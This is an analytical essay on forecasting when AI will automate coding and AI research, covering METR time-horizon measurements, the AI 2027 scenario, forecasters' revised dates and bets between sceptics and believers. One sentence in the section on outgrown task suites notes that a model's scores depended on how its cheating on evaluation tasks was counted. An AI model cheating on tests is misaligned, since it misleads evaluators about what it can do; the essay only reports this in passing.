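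The AI Futures Project has a more precise term for the strict version: a "superhuman AI researcher" fully automates AI research and development and makes all human researchers obsolete. Besides coding, this requires research taste, meaning the ability to set directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. Anthropic's "powerful AI" is at least as demanding, since Anthropic describes it as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. One of the tests Greenblatt derived from that description is whether AI can advance AI research without human help at least as fast as people would. He expects employees of AI companies to be able to tell fairly easily whether this has happened, but outsiders may have to wait if a company does not release its best models.

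### Speeding up research

Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year, regardless of which tasks AI does or whom it could replace. To tell whether it has been met, someone would have to choose a measure of progress and an earlier period to compare with, and then work out how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that a company can come close to this threshold while people remain in control. METR estimated that the pace there had doubled. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. But METR's range for the total was 1.3 to 3 times, so even if the 80% is exactly right, AI alone could have raised the pace to anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6 times the old one. The figure would also be higher if the pace were compared with a slower period than the previous year.

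### An agent that needs a complete specification

Given complete instructions and tests, an agent could reliably finish software projects that would take a person a month, yet be unable to decide what to build. Today's best agents are closer to this than to an all-round engineer.

Deciding what to build can mean choosing which project is worth doing or working out what a vague request requires. A superhuman coder doesn't need to choose projects, but it does need to handle vague requests. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two forecasting methods includes an AI much like this agent as an intermediate stage. The method starts from an AI that matches the best people on RE-Bench. The next stage is an AI that completes month-long projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests, on codebases of up to 20,000 lines. Lifland and Jurkovic then list what would still separate that AI from a superhuman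 coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave separate estimates. These are the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
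| Do the specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Run 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 25, 17 and 62 months. In all three forecasts, the agent is therefore still well short of a superhuman coder, though progress since 2024 has been faster than the pace used in the forecasts. The estimates for vague descriptions are especially uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval runs from less than a month to almost four years. He and Jurkovic based the estimate on how much worse agents did on RE-Bench when they couldn't make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one. That difference measures how much agents depend on having a score, which is only part of the difficulty of working out what somebody wants.

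The agent clearly qualifies as a research intern, because OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks. It would probably also be an 8-hour AI if the company's self-contained tasks came with good enough instructions.

Whether a fast agent with poor judgement is an automated coder depends on how much its speed makes up for that judgement. For example, a researcher might normally spend a day explaining an idea to the engineers, who then take four weeks to build it. With the agent, the researcher needs two weeks to write a full specification, and the agent builds it in a day. The project is done sooner without the engineers, but the researcher has taken over part of their job and has two weeks less for research. If that slows the company down overall, the agent fails the AI Futures Project's test. The test is less strict than "full automation of coding" sounds, because it measures the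 whole company's output regardless of who does which part of the work.

The agent isn't powerful AI, since it can't advance research without human help, but it could still double the pace of research if people supplied enough good ideas. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that in his group's model, unlimited coding labour speeds up software research by about 15 times. Beyond that, companies run short of computing power for experiments and of judgement about which ones to run. The overall effect would be smaller because software research is only one source of AI progress.

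### How long a horizon is enough?

Forecasting when the automated coder will arrive from METR's trend requires an estimate of the time horizon an AI would need. On AXRP, Lifland calls this one of the two biggest limitations of the approach, because people "disagree wildly" about what that horizon is.

In 2025, Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years at 80% reliability, while Jurkovic's was six weeks. At the latest growth rate METR measured, the horizon would take nearly two years to grow from six weeks to 10 years. Lifland's 80% confidence interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, which is about four years of progress at that rate.

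Requiring an AI to do 10-year tasks sounds absurd, because hardly any engineer works on one task for a decade. A commenter at AI Futures Project objected that an AI that reliably does such tasks would already be superhuman, since someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software engineering does only 10 years of it in a lifetime.

Lifland reasoned differently. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough for real work, measured by how long the best people take. He raised it to 10 years for METR's test tasks because they are tidier than real work and METR times less expert people on them. That is a correction by a factor of 20, so someone who thinks the difference between tests and jobs is smaller should require a much shorter horizon.

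Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, has been just as uncertain. In December 2025 he wondered whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of only one month or one as long as 100 years. By April 2026 he had cut his median requirement from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, this change brings the milestone about six months closer.

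The change is reasonable, since using a model can show that a given horizon is more useful in practice than he had thought. But Claude Opus 4.6 now shortens his forecast twice, once through this change and again because its METR score steepened the trend he extrapolates. And if the required horizon changes whenever a model impresses or disappoints him, it becomes harder to check whether his original forecast was right.

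In April 2026, Lifland still required a horizon of 125 years. In a discussion at AI Futures Project, he suggested that Kokotajlo accepts lower reliability and that Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder's tasks are shorter. They also differ on how to count work that many people do in parallel. Kokotajlo also thinks an AI may only need a horizon long enough to start improving itself quickly, because its horizon would then stay ahead of the tasks it faces. Lifland wrote that he didn't fully understand this last argument.

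Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds about seven doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at Lifland's doubling time of four and a half months. In the group's model, it delays the automated coder by only 14 months, because the model assumes that each doubling will probably be easier than the last. The table shows the effect of this assumption, starting from an 80% horizon of four hours, roughly Claude Mythos Preview's, and a first doubling that takes four months. The right-hand column uses the 2025 forecast's rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A one-year horizon means 2,000 working hours.

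| Required 80% horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22 months | 17 months |
| 1 year | 36 months | 24 months |
| 10 years | 49 months | 29 months |
| 125 years | 64 months | 33 months |
| Any length at all | Never | 40 months |

Setting the milestone at a time horizon of 125 years instead of one year moves its predicted date back by more than two years if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, or by about eight months if the doublings accelerate.

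Lifland's main argument for acceleration is that once tasks are long, making them longer requires few new skills. An AI that can do a five-minute task often needs skills that a one-minute task doesn't require. But an AI that can do a 100-year task must already be good at planning, noticing mistakes and changing course, and a 500-year task would mostly use the same skills. He also argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never reach.

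Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same past data with a horizon that becomes infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland agreed that this problem was unavoidable until people found a trend they could agree on. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also objects to how heavily the group's results depend on this one assumption. It forecasts a different milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

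An AI with a long horizon might still be unable to fully automate research engineering. Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen for powerful AI to arrive by early 2027, an outcome he thought very unlikely. In his sequence, AIs can complete most engineering tasks that take people many months, but full automation of research engineering comes about three months later. During those three months, they still fail at many things that only the best engineers can do in a week, and sometimes at quite small tasks. AI could, however, change the pace of research before it replaces anyone. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought progress might start to speed up substantially at horizons of about one month.

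### Are long projects bundles of short ones?

Ajeya Cotra of METR wondered in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) whether the idea of a time horizon breaks down for tasks that take several weeks. She takes seriously the possibility that a year-long project is really a collection of two-week jobs, in which case nobody needs an AI with a one-year horizon.

Her argument starts with short tasks, which are almost impossible to divide. If one person reads an error message, another changes a line and a third runs the test, debugging takes longer than if one person does it all, because each step depends on everything before it. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but whoever writes the game's rules soon needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project divides quite well. One person can build the checkout page of an online shop while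 another builds the stock list, and a written plan helps both. Teams nearly always divide projects that take years of labour.

Few year-long software projects are a single task in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Cotra suggests that most software projects of many person-months may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that is entirely true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Some agents would spend their 80 hours planning and assigning work, others would carry it out, and with good records no agent would need to understand the whole project.

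Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Even well-organised teams benefit when everyone understands the wider purpose of the project, and written tasks don't convey all of it. She thinks dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this understanding to do the pieces might itself be a two-month task.

Two months is over 300 hours, so an 80-hour agent couldn't write the plan. If planning always takes a third as long as the project, the agent could plan projects of at most 240 hours, or about six weeks. It could plan longer projects by dividing up the planning as well. A plan that takes 330 hours to write would then need its own 110-hour plan, which would need one of about 37 hours, and the agent could write that. But planning requires keeping the whole project in mind more than any other part of the work does, so it is probably the hardest part to divide.

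A more optimistic commenter at Redwood Research argues that at some horizon, an agent in charge of others should be able to break any project into pieces the others can handle, and guesses that eight hours is enough for most tasks. They also ask what a person would do to unblock agents that can do any eight-hour task but get stuck on a week-long one.

Agents that are better at single pieces of a project won't necessarily avoid problems that come from how the pieces fit together. In the Bun port, for example, agents were blocked because they were disrupting one another. Jarred Sumner noticed this and changed how they worked, which took him little time but required him to see the project as a whole. When Kimi Code divided a program among 20 agents, it misjudged how much time they had, and nobody tested the result. In ChainSWE, agents fixed far fewer faults when they had to build on their own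 earlier changes.

The word "consistently" also matters in Cotra's argument. A six-month project contains about twelve 80-hour pieces. If agents complete each piece 80% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, they complete all twelve only 7% of the time unless someone catches the failures. By Cotra's count, METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably.

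Cotra points out that agents are much cheaper and more patient than human teams, so they could write far more documentation and track their tasks far more closely than people would put up with. She therefore thinks the approach could work surprisingly well for many software projects. That seems most likely for projects like the port, where tests show whether the pieces work together.

If she is even partly right, one person's working time is a poor measure of how hard a long project is. A colleague of Cotra's proposed using the calendar time a large team would need instead. A thousand separate one-hour problems would then count as about an hour, while a fault that only one person can work on would still count as the full time that person needs. This would also help with Lifland and Kokotajlo's disagreement over parallel work. But someone would have to estimate how well a team could divide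 each project, and METR already finds it hard to estimate how long one person would take.

### Comparing AI spending with payroll

The layoff test for an automated coder is impractical because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI, so nobody will ever see the choice. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update added that imagining the choice doesn't help much either, because a company that gave up either one might fall behind its competitors and fail. Losing the engineers could also be anything from a catastrophe to a saving, and the definition doesn't specify how bad the loss may be.

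One of the update's authors accepted these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, saying the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. The closest thing to real evidence is OpenAI's survey, in which the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The automated coder milestone would require 100% for software engineers, and the survey was also hypothetical.

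Another commenter proposed watching for AI spending to reach a certain fraction of payroll. They argued that labour laws make layoffs a less reliable sign, but that a company spending almost as much on AI tokens as on engineers' salaries evidently values its AI coders as much as its human ones. Both amounts are in the company's accounts, so people who disagree about AI could still agree on the ratio.

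OpenAI's figures show the problem with using AI spending relative to researcher cost as a milestone for automation. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October. Over 250 working days, those rates come to about $150,000 and $600,000. Assuming, for illustration, that a researcher costs the company $500,000 a year, AI spending rose from 30% of that cost to 120% in about two months. Yet OpenAI's agents still failed at three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing inference code, and people still set the research priorities.

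High spending on AI shows that a company finds it useful, but doesn't show that the company can do without people. Airlines, for example, generally spend more on fuel than on pilots but still need pilots.

The ratio also depends on AI prices. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its ratio could be calculated from those or from the real cost of running the models, which only OpenAI knows. And if AI became cheap enough to do all of a company's coding for $10 a day, the company might never reach the milestone, even though it no longer needed its engineers. If it then laid them off, the ratio would jump because payroll had fallen.

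Kokotajlo would prefer to track uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires some engineers to work without AI. Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said METR could no longer measure it properly because nobody wanted to give up using AI. That reluctance is evidence of how much engineers value AI, but the layoff test also requires knowing how well a company would manage without the engineers.

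## Forecasts that named a target, and how they came out

The predicted dates for an automated coder are still in the future, so nobody can grade those forecasts yet. But forecasters also made predictions for the end of 2025 or 2026, such as the longest time horizon METR would report or how much AI would speed up research. Models overtook some of these forecasts within months and fell short of others. A few are hard to grade because METR ran out of long tasks and then changed its task suite.

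The table shows forecasts for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which made one of them, surveys panels of experts and of people with strong forecasting records.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction for the end of 2026 | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, in an informal poll | Late 2025 | 68% chance of a 50% horizon over 16 hours, 29% chance of one over 32 hours | About 40 hours, on a new suite |
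| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile about 15 to 40) | About 40 hours, on a new suite |
| Cotra | March 2026 | 50% horizon over 100 hours | About 40 hours, on a new suite |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks | Untested |

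### The longest 50% horizon

When Cotra made her first forecast, on 14 January, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, would have taken this to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might be faster. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

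So far, the January forecast has been closer than the March correction. Faisal cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is above the January median of 24 hours but well below the March guess of 100. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 100 hours in early 2027, about five months after Astra's September release. An unusually strong model in December could still make the March guess correct. The 40-hour figure is also second-hand, and its margin of error could easily include both 24 and 100 hours.

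The noisy score for Claude Opus 4.6 may be part of the reason she overshot. With a doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in February grows to about 90 by the end of the year, while eight hours, which METR's own checks made at least as believable, grows to about 60.

The METR staff had less evidence to base a forecast on. When they answered the poll, the best published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR had measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their answers implied a median forecast of a little over 20 hours. One reader objected that this was far above the trend, since it required nearly three doublings in about a year. If 40 hours is right, however, the staff's forecast was too low.

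The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If both horizons were reached, the staff score 0.10 on the 16-hour question and 0.50 on the 32-hour question. Their average of 0.30 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to both. But this is a poor test of their judgement, because only 12 people answered one question and 10 the other, and both questions depend on the same number.

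### Forecasts that outlived the task suite

The staff were better at anticipating problems with the measurement itself. In giving their probabilities, they assumed that METR would still report something like its current time horizon at the end of 2026, and on average they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. The suite had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

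In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", which practically settled whether a model had reached 16 hours but left open whether one had reached 32. In June, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, so a yes or a no to either question was defensible.

METR could report a number again with its new tasks, TH2, but the forecasters had made their predictions about the old suite. When METR enlarged that suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, though the model had not changed. If TH2 raised scores by as much, a 40-hour horizon on TH2 would correspond to about 26 hours on the old tasks. The answer to the 32-hour question would then be no, and Cotra's January median would be almost exactly right. The new tasks could also have lowered scores. Running the same models on both suites would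 help measure the difference, but old models are not always available. In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided most of this trouble by asking about the 80% horizon, which METR could still measure. Claude Mythos Preview scored 3 hours 6 minutes, a little below the four hours Naam read from METR's chart. That score was within the panels' predicted range almost eight months early. If newer models' 80% horizons are also about a fifth of their 50% horizons, the longest 80% horizon is now around eight hours, more than twice what the panels predicted.

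Several forecasters had expected growth to slow. Cotra started from the long-run trend, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and Greenblatt expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. He estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. Extending that pace from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would have given about 33 hours by September 2026, which is closer to the reported work week than Cotra's median for the end of the year.

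### Years to decades of easily checked work

Greenblatt's own forecast for the end of 2026 is much bolder but covers a narrower kind of work. In his article for Redwood Research, he predicted that AIs would complete half of a random sample of software projects that would take a person years to decades. The projects have to be reasonably difficult, easy and cheap to check, and possible without new ideas. He thought the best public models had already reached between a month and several years on this measure by 1 March, given a good scaffold and a budget similar to the cost of human labour.

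He had earlier expected models' horizons on this kind of work to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but later concluded that the ratio was around 20 and could plausibly be well over 100. The forecast now depends on that ratio. If METR's horizon is 40 hours, a ratio of 20 gives 800 hours, or just under five months of work. Reaching even one year, or 2,000 working hours, would take a ratio of 50. He expected these horizons to grow faster than METR's, so the ratio may have risen since March.

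No existing suite can show whether the forecast came true, because even the longest projects in MirrorCode and SWE-Marathon would take a person only months. The Bun port was large enough, but it was a single project that Sumner chose himself and supervised throughout.

The forecast specifies a date, a success rate and a budget, but it may still go ungraded, partly because a proper test would be expensive. At $150 an hour, a year of human work costs $300,000, so under Greenblatt's rule an evaluator could spend up to $12 million on one attempt at each of 20 two-year projects. The bill would be about $2.2 million if the cost per engineer-year matched Sumner's estimate for the Bun port. An AI company could afford that, but an outside group might not be able to, and it would also have to find 20 suitable projects with reliable tests.

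### The benchmark targets in *AI 2027*

*Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors to *AI 2027*, summarised the scenario when it came out in April 2025. In the scenario, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then start to boost AI research substantially in 2027. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", shows that the dates weren't firm. The scenario also came with benchmark predictions for much earlier dates.

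*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. That month, a commenter in the thread started by tdko pointed out that the best score had been about 64% when *AI 2027* appeared and was now only 75%. That was about half of the predicted gain. OpenAI later found flawed tests in the benchmark that would limit even a perfect agent to about 84% unless it guessed what they required, so the target looks worse in hindsight. The miss is therefore weaker evidence of slow progress than it seemed at the time.

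Under the scenario's accelerating trend, the 80% horizon would also reach four hours by the end of 2025. In December, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model, about a ninth of the predicted length. Another commenter in the thread had already called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the accelerating trend, and couldn't see how a model with eight times that horizon would arrive in 2025.

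The commenter was right about 2025. But Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in spring 2026, and at METR's latest growth rate the best models would have passed four hours by about June. Although the prediction was off by a factor of nine in hours, it was only about half a year late. Progress predicted to take nine months took roughly 14, which is 64% of the predicted pace. That figure is rough because the enlarged suite may account for some of the growth.

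The AI Futures Project compared the predictions in its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate it later raised to 75%. The scenario put human-level AI in mid-2027, 26 months after publication. At a constant 65%, it would take 40 months and arrive in August 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in about March 2028. But the scenario assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes over research, so the pace so far may be a poor guide to when later milestones arrive.

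Naam grades *AI 2027* much more harshly. Its chart predicted that by late 2026 AI would do tasks that take people months, and he calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. That figure partly reflects the difference between test tasks and ordinary work, but the prediction looks too high even on test tasks, since an 80% horizon of eight hours would be more than four doublings short of one month.

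### The speed-up that came early

Agents' test scores have lagged behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but their effect on research may be ahead of it. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR's November estimates for Anthropic are right, the AI-driven acceleration of research there is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had reportedly given only about a 4% chance that trends would accelerate in this way.

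Other forecasters were further off. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range for the total increase is 1.3 to 3 times, so its lowest figure equals Greenblatt's highest. Greenblatt's forecast could still be right if AI caused less of the increase than METR guesses.

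The AI Futures Project had also revised its forecast in the wrong direction, if METR is right. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding. METR reported a speed-up of that kind 11 months later.

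Progress can be behind the forecast on tests but ahead on speed-up, because *AI 2027* made separate assumptions about how quickly agents would improve and how much an agent of a given ability would help. Agents may have improved more slowly than predicted but helped more, or METR's estimate may be too high.

People also disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its own target. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it.

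METR's best estimate, 1.9 times, is just under the threshold. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed, so Cotra's reading is reasonable. She works at METR but was giving her own view, and she hadn't seen the unredacted report. Outsiders can't settle the question either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic as saying the report "is missing too much" and notes that Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence.

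### Current dates for the milestones

Some forecasters changed their dates by years because of the November report. In the table, "top-expert-dominating AI" means AI that could automate all white-collar work. "Parity" in AI research means that a company would be better off firing everyone who does the research than going back to the AI of 2020.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
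| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 | April 2026 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | Median of early 2030 | By spring 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Median of early 2031 | Spring 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Reaffirmed September 2026 |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median of 2027, previously about 2030 | November 2026 |
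| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | November 2026 |

Kokotajlo's forecast in the AI Futures Project's April update is now out of date. All the group's forecasters now expect the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Within 20 months, the group had published a scenario set in 2027, changed its forecasts to dates years later and then returned to 2027.

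Lifland moved his median by about three years, a large change, and the group names METR's report as the largest single influence. He and his colleagues presumably couldn't see the report's most important evidence. Their new forecast does at least have an early deadline. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether AI has replaced the researchers at a leading company. The forecast assumes that companies don't slow down on purpose, so if they do, it will be neither right nor wrong.

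The gap between two dates in such a table can also differ from the wait the forecaster expects between the two milestones. Greenblatt's median for top-expert-dominating AI is about three and a half years after his median for parity, but he expects the wait between them to be only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose reaching parity has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the next milestone then has the same chances, independently. The median for each step is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for the two together is 11 years. Subtracting the median for parity from the combined median suggests a ten-year wait after parity, but the median wait is one year.

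Anthropic's forecast is the next to fall due, at about the end of March 2027. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for AI this capable. By late November 2026, METR had found that people still controlled Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's agents could write only a quarter of their assigned inference code without help.

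## Finding a prediction target both sides would accept

Those forecasters chose their own targets. Choosing a target is harder for people who disagree, because they must agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. Several have tried to reach such an agreement.

### The bet under *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its authors were looking for critics to bet against. Cole Wyeth, who doubted that language models were close to human-level AI, offered on LessWrong to bet $100 that AI agents wouldn't have replaced human AI engineers by 2027. He would pay $50 if the result was hard to decide.

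Daniel Kokotajlo asked Wyeth to write his own scenario for the next one to three years. He argued that *AI 2027* would get some things right and others wrong, so without a rival scenario to compare it with, they would both be tempted to read events as confirming their own views. Wyeth replied that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of them by mid-2028, so the two clearly disagreed, but they might have had to wait almost five years for the answer.

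Kokotajlo wanted a prediction that would resolve before 2027 and suggested using METR's time horizon, asking whether the best score a year later would be at least four times the current one. Wyeth expected a plateau but was more confident that the score wouldn't rise 16-fold in two years. Kokotajlo said his timelines would lengthen significantly if the trend faltered, and Wyeth said he would become very worried if it continued.

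Another commenter didn't accept the test. He could easily imagine a model passing METR's eight-hour tasks 21 months later, but he didn't think that model could do a day of a software engineer's work, even with the information on the engineer's workstation. He expected performance on real work to fall further and further behind the benchmark.

The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours within eight months, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours after 13 months, so Wyeth was wrong about the benchmark. The test that worked for Kokotajlo and Wyeth couldn't have changed the other commenter's mind. His predictions have held up so far. METR's horizon passed eight hours on schedule, while OpenAI's records suggest that in October 2026 its agents completed only about half of real tasks lasting a little over two hours.

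Wyeth and Kokotajlo also made a bet on METR's benchmark, apparently on whether the horizon would reach eight hours by 2027. Wyeth conceded after METR published its score for Claude Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity. Wyeth had earlier argued, in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, that METR's graph didn't justify expecting human-level AI before 2030. He has since added a note at the top saying it looks like he was wrong.

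He could have disputed the result, because METR's estimate for that model was uncertain enough to allow a true horizon below eight hours, but Claude Mythos Preview would soon have made that argument pointless. The bet gave both men a clear result. Wyeth now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not, though he wrote that METR's metric wasn't the only, or even the main, reason he changed his mind.

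### What counts as realistic

In another LessWrong thread, a sceptic who was apparently also Wyeth said that competent agentic behaviour would make him at least 75% confident in short timelines. Asked what that meant, he agreed that he would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software engineering tasks passed 8 to 16 hours.

The person questioning the sceptic had suggested messy tasks that take a skilled person a week and in which the AI must ask whoever set the task to clear up ambiguities. The questioner wanted to exclude failures caused by poor vision, such as those in Pokémon games, or by being easy to trick. The sceptic wanted to count the second kind because he thought an agent that other people's bad arguments can fool will also fool itself, which would ruin long projects. The questioner replied that automating AI research might not require such robustness.

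Neither of them defined "realistic", and by late 2026 the word decides the answer.

| What "realistic" means | Evidence | Past 8 to 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained tasks like METR's | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | Yes |
| Large projects that are easy to check | Redwood Research's estimate of a month to several years | Yes |
| Work that OpenAI's staff delegate | A little over two hours at 50% success | No |
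| Patches that maintainers would merge | About 8 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No, but the model is from 2025 |

A believer can honestly cite the top two rows and a sceptic the bottom two. To avoid this, they would have needed to say in 2025 who would choose the tasks and who would judge the results.

### Week-long projects, as seen from 2023

The same problem came up in 2023, in the comments on a LessWrong dialogue called "AI Timelines". Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, had argued that AI might be able to replace 99% of remote jobs within four years. Steve Newman, a veteran software engineer, thought this very unlikely and used week-long software projects as his example. He argued that such projects need long-term memory and a lot of trial and error, and that AI companies lacked large amounts of training data for either. He doubted that anyone would solve these problems well enough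 for everyday use by 2027. Kokotajlo said he was already seeing significant progress on them, and that he would admit to being totally wrong about something if four more years didn't bring much more.

Kokotajlo asked for predictions they could bet on. Newman proposed measuring how long a coding AI could work independently, at which point it would arguably be an "engineering AI". He gave two versions:

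- The AI can complete 80% of real-world tasks that would take time X for a reasonably skilled engineer who already knows the codebase.
- People often find it productive to give the AI a task and let it run for time X before they check on it.

Newman preferred the first because it was less ambiguous. He chose 80% because an unreliable AI could reach a much lower figure by luck, while a much higher one might require superhuman performance.

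The two versions give very different values of X. In the first, X is about 16 minutes on OpenAI's real tasks, by a rough calculation from the company's published rates. In the second, it is at least several hours and probably days on a suitable project, since one MirrorCode run lasted 19 days. Whether someone won a bet on "a coding AI that can work independently for a day" would therefore depend on the version used.

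Newman also wanted a target that directly tested long-term memory and exploratory work, but said he didn't know how to construct one. So even the version he preferred did not directly measure what made him doubt Kokotajlo.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the original dialogue, revisited it about a year later. She had funded several benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected agents to solve nearly all of them within two to three years. Agents were on course to do so in half that time, and her timelines had shortened. But she had also expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use, and none existed yet. She would have counted such an assistant as evidence for short timelines. Kokotajlo gave its absence little weight, because he had never expected useful assistants much more than a year or two before superintelligence.

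### Seven events and an even bet

To avoid depending on one measure, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu listed seven events in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The events included very high scores on benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of the seven would happen by the start of 2026.

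One reader answered that almost none of them would happen even by 2030, though he declined to bet money. But by early 2025, traders in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

A list protects both sides if one benchmark turns out to be faulty. But because any two events are enough, the easiest two decide the bet. Those were always likely to be tests of answering questions, which computers can score and companies can train for. Losing is little evidence of progress on the dishwasher task, and none of the seven events required an agent to carry out a long software project. Somebody who expected models to excel at exams but remain poor engineers would have been right to bet against Barnett and Besiroglu, even while agreeing with them about timelines.

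### Four conditions

These attempts suggest that a target both sides can accept has to meet four conditions:

- The two sides give it clearly different probabilities.
- It resolves early enough for people to act on the answer.
- Both sides would agree on what the result was.
- The result bears on what each side cares about.

Targets that meet the first three conditions often fail the fourth. For example, a benchmark score a year from now is easy to check, and people will bet on it at different odds, but one side can usually lose without being wrong about anything important. Good targets will be rare if all four conditions are necessary, but some of the conditions are less strict than they look.

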